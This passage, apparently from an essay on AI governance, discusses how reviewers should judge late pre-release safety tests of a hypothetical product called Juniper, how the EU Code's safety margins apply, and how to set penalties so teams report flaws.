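2. whether anyone had suggested it before sign-off, who declined it, and why
3. what the company's threat models and the published research contained about the risk at that time
4. what the test cost, and what it would have cost before release

Juniper's head of safety can read the nine failures on Tuesday and restrict the product on Wednesday. In the following month, two reviewers read the record and decide whether a competent team would have planned the test. They don't need the test result to decide this, so the company can withhold it to reduce the effect of hindsight. If the reviewers get it wrong, they may be unfair to a manager, but their mistake won't cause anyone to miss a flaw. Foreseeability is a reasonable question for this later review because there is time to answer it properly.

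A late test doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. The team may have estimated before launch that the test wasn't worth a three-day delay, and written that down. That decision can be right even if the test later finds something. The strongest criticism in the record should be for cases where someone proposed a test and nobody answered, or where the company's own threat models listed a risk without a test for it.

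A developer that misses foreseeable risks should have less freedom in the future. If reviewers conclude that Juniper's team keeps missing them, the company could give the next assessment more time or have an outsider review the plan. The EU Code already provides a way to do this. Developers must leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they must account for uncertainties that include how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose late tests keep finding problems should therefore need a wider margin next time, which may mean stronger safeguards or a smaller release. The added cost gives managers a reason to plan the tests before launch.

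A team that expects to be punished for late discoveries will stop making them, so penalties should be set with care. Suppose a team notices a flaw that someone outside the company has a 30% chance of eventually finding. The penalty for an outside discovery must be more than about 3.3 times as heavy as the penalty for reporting the flaw, or the team will do better by keeping quiet. The simplest solution is to make the penalty for reporting very small. When the engineer brings in her three hundred conversations, her manager should thank her, fix Juniper, and ask at the next planning meeting why nobody had thought of them before.
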